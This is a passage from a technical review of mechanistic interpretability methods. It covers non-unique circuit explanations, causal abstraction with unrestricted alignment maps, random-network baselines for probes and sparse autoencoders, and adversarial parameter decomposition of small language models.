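Editing experiments can compare a few locations in a language model, but they cannot test every possible explanation of what it does. In a network with only a handful of neurons, a computer can check a large share of the possible explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks trained on logical functions. Three of the four researchers later wrote the study of how much automatically discovered circuits vary.

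Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A complete explanation has to specify which intermediate steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

Researchers can look for an explanation of a network's behaviour in two ways. They can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute, as Wang and colleagues did for the prediction of names in GPT-2 small. Or they can choose an algorithm and search the network for neurons that carry out its steps.

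### Finding the circuit, then its meaning

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed. In the XOR network, 85 of these subnetworks gave the right answer every time.

They then looked for a logical meaning for each neuron in these circuits. A cut-off divides a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and a logic gate fits if it produces those values from the values of the neurons before it. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, which makes 45,543 in total. (An illustration in the paper gives a count of 25 without explaining the difference.)

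A second XOR network, which the paper lists in more detail, shows where so many readings come from. In one of its circuits, two neurons in the first hidden layer compute NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A neuron in the next layer fits two different gates equally well:

| Network's inputs | NAND neuron | NOR neuron | Reading 1: NOT the NAND neuron | Reading 2: neither neuron is 1 |
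|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No input produces this | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The readings disagree only in the last row. An experimenter could force that combination by setting both neurons, and the result would favour one reading.

The choice of cut-off is a harder problem. The same neuron's activation is low when the inputs differ, higher when both are 0, and highest when both are 1. With a low cut-off it detects that the inputs are equal, and with a higher one it detects that both are 1. Its activation contains both pieces of information, so which description is right depends on what later neurons do with it.

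### Interchange interventions on an XOR network

Researchers who start from an algorithm need a way to test whether a network carries it out. The usual standard is causal abstraction, which requires a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

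In practice, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result of every patch. They choose two inputs, a base and a source, and run the network on the base with the neurons under test set to their values from the source run. They then make the same substitution in the corresponding variable of the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the outputs agree.

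Consider a network with two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂,

whose answer is 1 if y is greater than ½. It computes XOR correctly. A candidate algorithm first computes P = A OR B and Q = A AND B, and then returns P AND NOT Q. Suppose that h₁ corresponds to P and h₂ to Q.

When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), interchanging P gives P = 1 from the source and Q = 0 from the base. The algorithm then returns 1, although it normally returns 0 for both inputs. In the network, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so y = 2 and the answer is also 1. The algorithm and the network agree for all 16 pairs of inputs, whether P or Q is interchanged, so both accuracies are 100%.

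An alternative algorithm computes R = A AND NOT B and S = B AND NOT A, and returns R OR S. It returns the correct output for every ordinary input. But if h₁ corresponds to R, the same interchange gives R = 0 and S = 0, so the algorithm returns 0 while the network returns 1. They agree for only 10 of the 16 pairs, or 62.5%. Matching R to other units does not help, because h₁ and h₂ depend only on A + B, so they can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1).

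Interchange interventions can thus rule out an algorithm that ordinary inputs cannot, but they may still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their main XOR network and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with 100% accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

### How different the surviving explanations are

For the second XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas. Four passed, with 12 perfect alignments in total. The four form two pairs of near-identical formulas. One pair is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) and the same formula with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped in both intermediate steps. The other two formulas also differ only in the meanings of 0 and 1 in their intermediate steps. Both compute XOR and then combine it with A OR B, which never changes the answer.

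If mirror images count as one explanation, six alignments of two algorithms remain. Some of this variety arises because either of two similar neurons can represent A OR B, and either of two similar neurons can represent XOR. The raw totals therefore overstate the number of distinct explanations, but even a generous reduction leaves more than one.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

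Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. These results don't establish how many explanations a language model has, because nobody can enumerate its circuits.

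### Aligning almost any network with any algorithm

An interchange intervention does not have to replace whole neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a more general version, which uses an alignment map, φ, to turn a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. The experimenter replaces some of these coordinates with values from the source run, then uses the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used on the name task, trains such a map until the patched network gives the algorithm's answers. It normally allows only rotations or similar linear maps.

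The definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ may be arbitrarily complex, some map achieves 100% accuracy for any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
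- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, and so does the algorithm.

The rival XOR algorithm shows why this works. If a hidden layer has different activations for each of the four inputs, a sufficiently complex map can calculate R from those activations and put it in its own coordinate. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, interchanging R combines R = 1 with the remaining coordinates of (0, 0). No input produces this combination, so the inverse map can assign any unused activations to it. Since the algorithm outputs 1 here, the map can assign activations very close to those of (1, 0), for which the network also outputs 1. Repeating this for every combination produces a perfect score, even if no step in the network computes R.

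This result does not apply to the two-unit network above, because that network violates the second assumption. Large networks are less likely to violate it. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption, if rounding is ignored.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps aligned the natural algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while complex maps aligned it almost perfectly in all three. Complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy in a network with random weights, though guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. No map got much above 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the items. The theorem guarantees only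 that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps they trained were too small to express it.

Their other task was completing names, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names recur and then chooses one of them. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but with a complex map, the accuracy was perfect for models of every size before any training.

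A model with random weights does not complete names, so it has no name-completing mechanism. It also violates the theorem's last assumption. The map must have supplied the solution itself, using whatever information about the sentence remained in the random activations. This is the clearest evidence that we can learn very little about a network from a perfect interchange score when the map has no limits.

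### Simple maps, new inputs and levels of description

Restricting the map is the most obvious remedy. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end, as a useful measure should. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may be solving part of the task.

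The restriction also assumes that networks represent the relevant quantities linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some do not, and a linear search would miss those non-linear representations. In the matching task, the low linear score in the third layer could mean that the layer held the information in a non-linear form, or that the complex map computed the information itself. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

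Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. The perfect map in the proof is essentially a lookup table, and the proof doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data. The trained maps worked on new sentences, but those sentences contained names seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. This test is easy to run and exposes memorisation. It is less decisive against a map that has learned its own general solution, because that map would also work on new names.

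One can also accept more than one explanation. In the two-unit network, an algorithm with one intermediate step, Z = A XOR B, achieves 100% if Z corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together. It doesn't contradict the OR and AND account, because it describes the same computation in less detail. Many sciences use several levels of description.

This defence does not cover most of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They held the goal and the kind of simplification fixed, and called explanations incompatible if they had different steps or placed the same steps in different neurons. They consider a pragmatic view on which this is harmless as long as an explanation helps someone predict or control the network. But the disagreements can matter for control, because if two explanations place the same step in different neurons, someone who wants to disable that step may have to choose between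 different interventions.

Further interventions can help in choosing among explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions to the test can shrink the set of perfect explanations but not enlarge it. A simplicity requirement is less dependable, as it did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues.

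### Film reviews and a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats this exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights randomized. The model processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For every layer, the analysis averaged the activations over each sentence, extracted their main patterns of variation, and calculated how each pattern correlated with the labels. Several correlations had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

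A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real relationship. Out of 200 unrelated patterns, about ten would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons and predicts that none of these correlations would survive it.

It also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations. The probe did better than chance on sentences it was not trained on. Multiple testing does not explain this result as easily, because some information about the review can pass through random layers. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and a random network responds differently to different words.

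The paper therefore proposes a comparison with a computational null, a system known to lack the mechanism sought. Researchers apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies).

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p is 1/101 (about 0.01) with 100 copies and 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20.

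Three tests with 100 copies each show what difference this makes:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show a rising trend, so training may have added something that this test was too weak to establish.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did better than the random copies. Much of the information about whether a word is a noun or a verb is already in the word itself.
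- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m.** Here the random copies kept the trained word embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network.

Dead-salmon results can remain even when the comparison randomises all the weights, contrary to the paper's claim. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty would still pass, and testing every layer separately raises the chance that at least one layer does.

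### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Probes look for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for properties nobody has specified. They approximate a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where most of the coefficients z are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language.

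A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model describe them. The language model receives passages in which a feature was active and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to tell passages with correctly marked words from those with incorrectly marked ones. The AUC measures how well it does this, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

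In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had entirely random weights, while another kept the trained word embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each occurrence of a word.

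For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in the smallest model. This agrees with an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. The autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar for trained and randomised versions.

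Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Most features in the randomised models responded to only one word or a few, in both early and late layers. A feature that responds only to "the" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though it reflects no learned computation. The spread is a crude measure of abstraction, because the noise control also had a high value.

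Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated description of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
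| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters because editing is an intervention, and a successful edit still was not evidence that the features had captured how the model works. The same was true of the edits at randomly chosen attention heads.

The "soft-frozen" baseline is less random than its name suggests. It lets each direction turn until its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A direction can therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in a space of Gemma's size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this autoencoder can still learn a great deal in training. Other baselines fix the directions completely, or fix the weights that determine when each feature is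 active.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check whether autoencoders recovered them. When all features were equally common, one widely used type of autoencoder reconstructed about 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, though the failure depends on the autoencoder's design.

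### Structure that random networks inherit from their inputs

A random network can preserve structure in its inputs. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few underlying features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so a sparse autoencoder may still find the features. Heap and colleagues observed in small simulations that random layers with a ReLU can even make activations look sparser than their inputs. They leave open which of these effects explains their results with language models.

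Some explanations of random networks are therefore true. A feature that is active for one word really does detect that word, and a probe that predicts sentiment from random activations has found real information. The mistake would be to conclude that training produced it, or that the network uses it. Which mistake a comparison can expose depends on what the comparison system leaves intact:

| Comparison system | What stays the same | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
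|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed something |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the word embeddings | The layers after the embeddings contributed something |
| An earlier training checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Later training contributed something |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The activations are related to the labels |

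An equal score is not evidence for the claim in the last column, but the claim may still be true, because two networks can have the same average score for different reasons. Heap and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out that sparse autoencoders find learned features, and the difference in how widely features respond suggests that they do.

A network with random weights can still contain a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and these too had several valid explanations. Such a network can't serve as a null for claims about that gate, because something in it computes the gate.

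Comparing with a random network also cannot help us choose between explanations that all describe a working mechanism. The 45,543 circuit readings came from a network that computes XOR perfectly. A random network that fails at XOR would have no perfect circuits, so all of those readings would pass the comparison.

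## Splitting a language model's weights into parts that can be removed

Parameter decomposition rewrites each of a network's weight matrices as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. If this works, researchers can explain how a model handles a sentence by examining those few parts, and they know which weights to change to alter its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into features instead, but a feature does not show which weights produce it or use it.

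Two versions of parameter decomposition from 2025 worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a complete language model with 67 million parameters.

### Parts that read one direction and write another

Each part is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, like the rank-one edits that change single facts. For an input x, it adds (v·x)u to the output, so it depends only on the component of x along v and changes the output only along u.

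Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). It is the sum of two parts:

- Part A reads the first entry of the input and writes (2, 0) for each unit of it.
- Part B reads the second entry and writes (1, 1) for each unit of it.

For the input (3, 0), W gives (6, 0), all of which comes from part A. Part B acts only on a direction that is absent from this input, so it contributes (0, 0) and removing it does not change the output. For the input (3, 1), W gives (7, 1), and removing B would change the output to (6, 0). Whether removing B changes the output thus depends on the input, although B's weights are always the same.

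The same matrix also splits in other ways. For example, part C could read the sum of both entries and write (1, 1), while part D reads the first entry and writes (1, −1). C and D also add up to W, but the network needs both for the input (3, 0), since C contributes (3, 3) and D contributes (3, −3). If most inputs have only one non-zero entry, A and B are the better split because the network needs fewer parts per input. If both entries are always positive, the network always needs both parts of either split, so the number of parts needed gives no reason to prefer one.

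### Four requirements

Training adjusts the parts to meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Any one input needs few parts.
- Removing any set of unneeded parts, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The parts never sum exactly to the weights, so a remainder Δ makes up the difference: W = Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ. A penalty keeps the remainder small, and training always treats it as unneeded.

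A separate neural network decides which parts an input needs. It reads the model's activations and gives every part a causal importance g, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (needed), at every word. Training then multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A part with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and a part with g = 0.3 any strength from 0.3 to 1. The output should match the original model's output for all values of r, and a penalty on the importances keeps the number of needed parts low.

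A rank-one part is not necessarily simple, because two parts that write the same direction in response to unrelated inputs add up to another rank-one matrix. Training therefore also penalises parts that are needed on many inputs. If a part is needed n times in a batch of text, its penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). Ignoring the constant, the penalty is 666 for one part needed 100 times and 567 in total for two parts needed 50 times each, so splitting a part that does two jobs lowers the penalty.

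### Removing parts in any combination

Removing components one at a time can hide redundancy, as with the name-completing heads in GPT-2 small. Removing all supposedly unneeded parts at once can also mislead. Suppose a later step of a network answers "yes" if a total lies between 1 and 5.

| | Nothing removed | P removed | Q removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair: P and Q each add 1 | 2, yes | 1, yes | 1, yes | 0, no |
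| Cancelling pair: P adds 4, Q subtracts 4, other parts add 3 | 3, yes | −1, no | 7, no | 3, yes |

If two parts, P and Q, cancel each other out, removing them together would make both seem unneeded, although each has a large effect on its own. If the network also has to work when only one of them is removed, P and Q cannot both count as unneeded.

The requirement also rules out a kind of cheating. A decomposition could have a separate part for every text in the training data, each designed to give the right output for that text alone, plus one more part to make them all add up to the model's weights. The output would always match with only the designated part switched on, but not once other parts can be on as well, because they interfere.

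Testing every combination is impossible because, at a typical word, the 67-million-parameter model needed about 205 of 9,972 parts, which leaves 2⁹⁷⁶⁷ ways of removing whole parts. The 2025 predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition, chose the values of r at random. Random choices measure the average error well but can miss rare combinations that cause large errors. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts contribute noise to a total, half +0.01 each and half −0.01 each. Random values of r typically change the total by about 0.1, but removing only the 500 negative parts changes it by 5.

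The 2026 method trains the parts to withstand an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, a later adversarial search found removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

The noise example also shows why they do not require complete robustness. Noise that cancels out is harmless in normal use, but an adversary that could tune its removals to each text could always exploit it. Their evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same removals for 128 texts at once, which favours flaws that affect many texts.

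### Results on a four-layer model

The model has four layers and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters, but did not decompose its word embeddings. The table shows how well the model predicts the next word with different parts switched on. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

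| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

Switching off the supposedly unneeded parts raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they contribute something, though each may matter little.

The adversary found much larger discrepancies. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities are from the original ones, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give at most 10.8. Removing some sets of supposedly unneeded parts therefore ruins the output, and the decomposition meets the removability requirement only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues want more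 robustness but don't know how much is enough.

The researchers also compared their parts with transcoders, which are wide networks trained to imitate a layer while using few of their units at a time. When each method was trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for a given number of active elements. This comparison favoured parameter decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on single layers. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, though these transcoders did well mainly under the conditions they had trained for.

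A language model could pick out the one text that did not activate a part about as well as it could for a unit of an ordinary transcoder, provided that importances below 0.1 counted as zero. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold. Transcoders used nearly all their units, which suggests that they divide the same patterns more finely as they get more units.

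Training can find different parts from different random starting points, even when the number of parts is stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, cite a comparison of full decompositions of this model from different starting points. The average cosine similarity between a part and its closest counterpart was 0.51 for the direction it reads and 0.48 for the direction it writes, which correspond to angles of about 60 degrees. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a mechanism that always uses two or more directions together can be split in many ways, like the matrix W when both entries are always positive. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the values of the individual parts meaningless in such cases.

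Several attention heads in the model's second layer attend to recent words. Removing one part of the query matrix greatly reduced this attention in all of them, while removing any other query part made no distinguishable difference. A circuit made of whole heads would obscure this shared mechanism by dividing it among several components and mixing it with whatever else those heads do.

### A pronoun and a closing bracket

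Bushnaq and colleagues explain a particular prediction by searching for a small set of parts that still produces it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. They ran the search with and without the adversary, then tested both results. The table shows the probability of "her".

| Treatment of all other parts | Six parts, found without the adversary | 150 parts, found with the adversary |
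|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 89.5% | 100% |
| Set to random strengths | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Set by the adversary | Below 0.05% | 44.3% |

Four of the six parts carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six parts also complete "The lady lost" correctly. But they give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, so they omit whatever lowers that probability in the whole model. The adversary can also destroy the prediction by switching on parts outside these six.

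The larger set has a similar problem, since it raises the probability of "her" from 59% to 100% when all other parts are off. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's own probability, so there was little benefit in keeping parts that favour other words.

For "The prince lost", the search with the adversary found 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 found for the princess sentence. Without the adversary, it again found six. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only the six parts found for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model defaults to male pronouns.

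The model also closes angle brackets, giving ">" a probability of 55% after "< u , v". Removing two parts of its MLP layers lowers this to 5% and makes other symbols such as ")" more likely, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer matches it to the opening one.

The attention layers carry the information about the opening bracket forward. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant output parts of the second attention layer from the full model, the probability of ">" fell to 1.5%. When they removed the same parts from the set of 158 found for this prediction, with everything else switched off, the probability stayed at almost 100%. Anyone relying on the second test would have concluded that the layer was irrelevant. When the adversary set the other parts, the probability fell to 2.1%, which agrees with the full-model result.

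Bushnaq and colleagues also draw diagrams of how the parts influence one another. They estimate these influences from gradients, which can understate an effect when an attention head is already close to its maximum. The diagrams show where information flows but are not enough to calculate the model's output, so the researchers describe their explanations as incomplete.

### Changing one part by hand

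Six parts in the third MLP layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction that one of these parts writes with the direction that raises the probability of "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small low-rank changes to the same weight matrix. With 947 examples, the trained changes achieved the same goal with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With 10 examples, the trained changes had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby words but more on text in general. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case.

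The edit keeps the direction that the part reads and replaces the direction it writes. The edit's success supports the claim that the part detects the start of an emoticon, but it isn't evidence of what the part originally did with that information, because the edit replaced the original write direction.

### Decomposing only what a task needs

Fully decomposing a large model would take a lot of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only what the model needs to process a chosen kind of text, and leave everything else in the remainder Δ. They train on both this target text and general text. On the target text, the adversary can remove the remainder, so the parts have to reproduce the model's output without it. On general text, the remainder stays in place, and a penalty discourages reliance on the parts.

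They first applied this to the four-layer model and CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The run used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on English and every other language they tried. Removing individual parts that rarely matter outside CSS made the full model worse at CSS but did not change its performance on other languages.

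The next experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorised two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 parts, some of which mattered for only one of the lines. Removing the parts specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

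In a harder test, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of parts, each with one part for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the directions that the parts in each pair write. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions hardly changed on most other text. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not select them from many failed attempts. The swap is better evidence than the emoticon edit because it depends on both the direction each part reads and the direction it writes. For the model to complete "import numpy as" with "pd", the numpy part has to detect numpy, and the direction taken from the pandas part has to lead to "pd". Training also never rewarded the parts for working after a swap.

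A control decomposition used only the two lines of code, without the general text. Its parts reproduced both completions, but removing them did heavy damage elsewhere. With so little text, training leaves the parts arbitrary in every direction that the two lines don't use. The data lack excitation, much as they do when a forgetting rate is fitted to students who never take a break.

These are short, memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit. They also built a small model that copies a number by two separate routes, either of which is enough, and found that the decomposition missed many parts of these routes. A similar check suggested that the CSS decomposition is incomplete too. Erasing a fact requires finding every copy of it, and penalising the number of needed parts makes this harder.

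### A less favourable test on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared adversarial parameter decomposition with their own method on three existing language models. Their method ties each part of the weights to a feature of the activations. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of the weight matrix itself, so the training signal does not have to pass through all later layers.

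In the intruder test, a language model must identify which one of five examples does not activate a part, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. In the editing test, Cao and colleagues chose a feature, removed the parts that affected it most, and measured to what extent the change was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means removing random parts would have done equally well.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
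|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder test, new method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Editing test, adversarial decomposition | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing test, new method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, adversarial decomposition produced parts that the language model could not distinguish better than chance. Ignoring low importances did not help much. Edits made with adversarial decomposition were no better than random removals on any of the three models.

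The comparison has several weaknesses. Cao and colleagues tested one matrix per model: an MLP input matrix in the first layer of GPT-2, an MLP output matrix in the middle of Gemma, and an attention output matrix in Qwen. The poor results on larger models could therefore reflect the matrix's depth or type as well as model size. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings of their method need extensive tuning, which is difficult for outsiders to do well. The editing test also measures success using features from a sparse autoencoder, which may not capture a model's mechanisms well.

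The two methods also have different aims. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that any set of unneeded parts be removable, because including them had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Their parts can therefore be easier to interpret even if they don't meet the standard that the adversary is supposed to enforce. Still, the results show that other researchers have not yet repeated the success on a four-layer model with larger models.

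### How much the training objective decides

Causal importance is the output of another network, trained to keep the number of needed parts low, rather than a property of the model itself. A stronger penalty on that number produces fewer needed parts and a worse match, so the count of 205 parts per word depends on the penalty chosen. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a part's effect on the output is a matter of degree, and suggest replacing the single cut-off with a range.

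Redundancy makes the choice more arbitrary. In the redundant pair example, the network needs either P or Q, but not both. The penalty favours labelling one as needed and the other as unneeded, but nothing about the model determines which. Concluding that the model uses P and not Q would therefore be wrong, even if the decomposition met every requirement.

The number of parts also depends on the text used for training. On the four-layer model, the full decomposition needed 1,708 parts for the two import lines, while the targeted one found 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that parts which always act together on the target text can merge into one. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the number of parts the model uses for these lines is not an estimand until someone specifies the range of text over which the parts must be distinct.

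The network that assigns the importances could also do some of the model's computation. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Its choice of 205 parts out of nearly 10,000 can convey a lot of information about the right answer, much as an unrestricted alignment map can supply a solution that the network under study lacks. The adversary limits this by switching other parts back on, but only to the extent that the decomposition withstands the adversary.

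Other findings depend less on the objective. Removing the two MLP parts from the full model makes it lose track of which bracket to close, and swapping two pairs of parts exchanges "np" and "pd". These results come from intervening on the model's actual weights, and they would hold even if a different decomposition had suggested the interventions. They show what these parts can do in the model, but not that only one division into parts is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a principled measure of how simple a part is, and choosing between divisions that pass the same tests would require one.

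### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easy to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. After pruning the models for simple tasks, they found small circuits whose units often matched recognisable concepts.

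With so few connections, researchers can study individual weights without first choosing a decomposition. However, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also explain the specially trained models, not the ones people already use, although Gao and colleagues report preliminary results on adapting the method to existing models.

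## Proposed rules for reporting causal claims, and the objections to them

A faithfulness score of 87% or a count of 205 parts per word depends on choices that readers cannot guess from the number. Three position papers propose rules for reporting such choices, each addressing a different mistake. Joshi and colleagues want the wording of a claim to match its evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that authors should state the assumptions connecting the evidence to the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate, which can be uncertain, biased or one of several that fit the data.

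### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to specify the estimand, the class of interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class of explanations that the evidence leaves open. They compare claims and evidence for three common methods:

| Method | Claim often made | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are a unique set of concepts | A few directions at a time reconstruct the activations |
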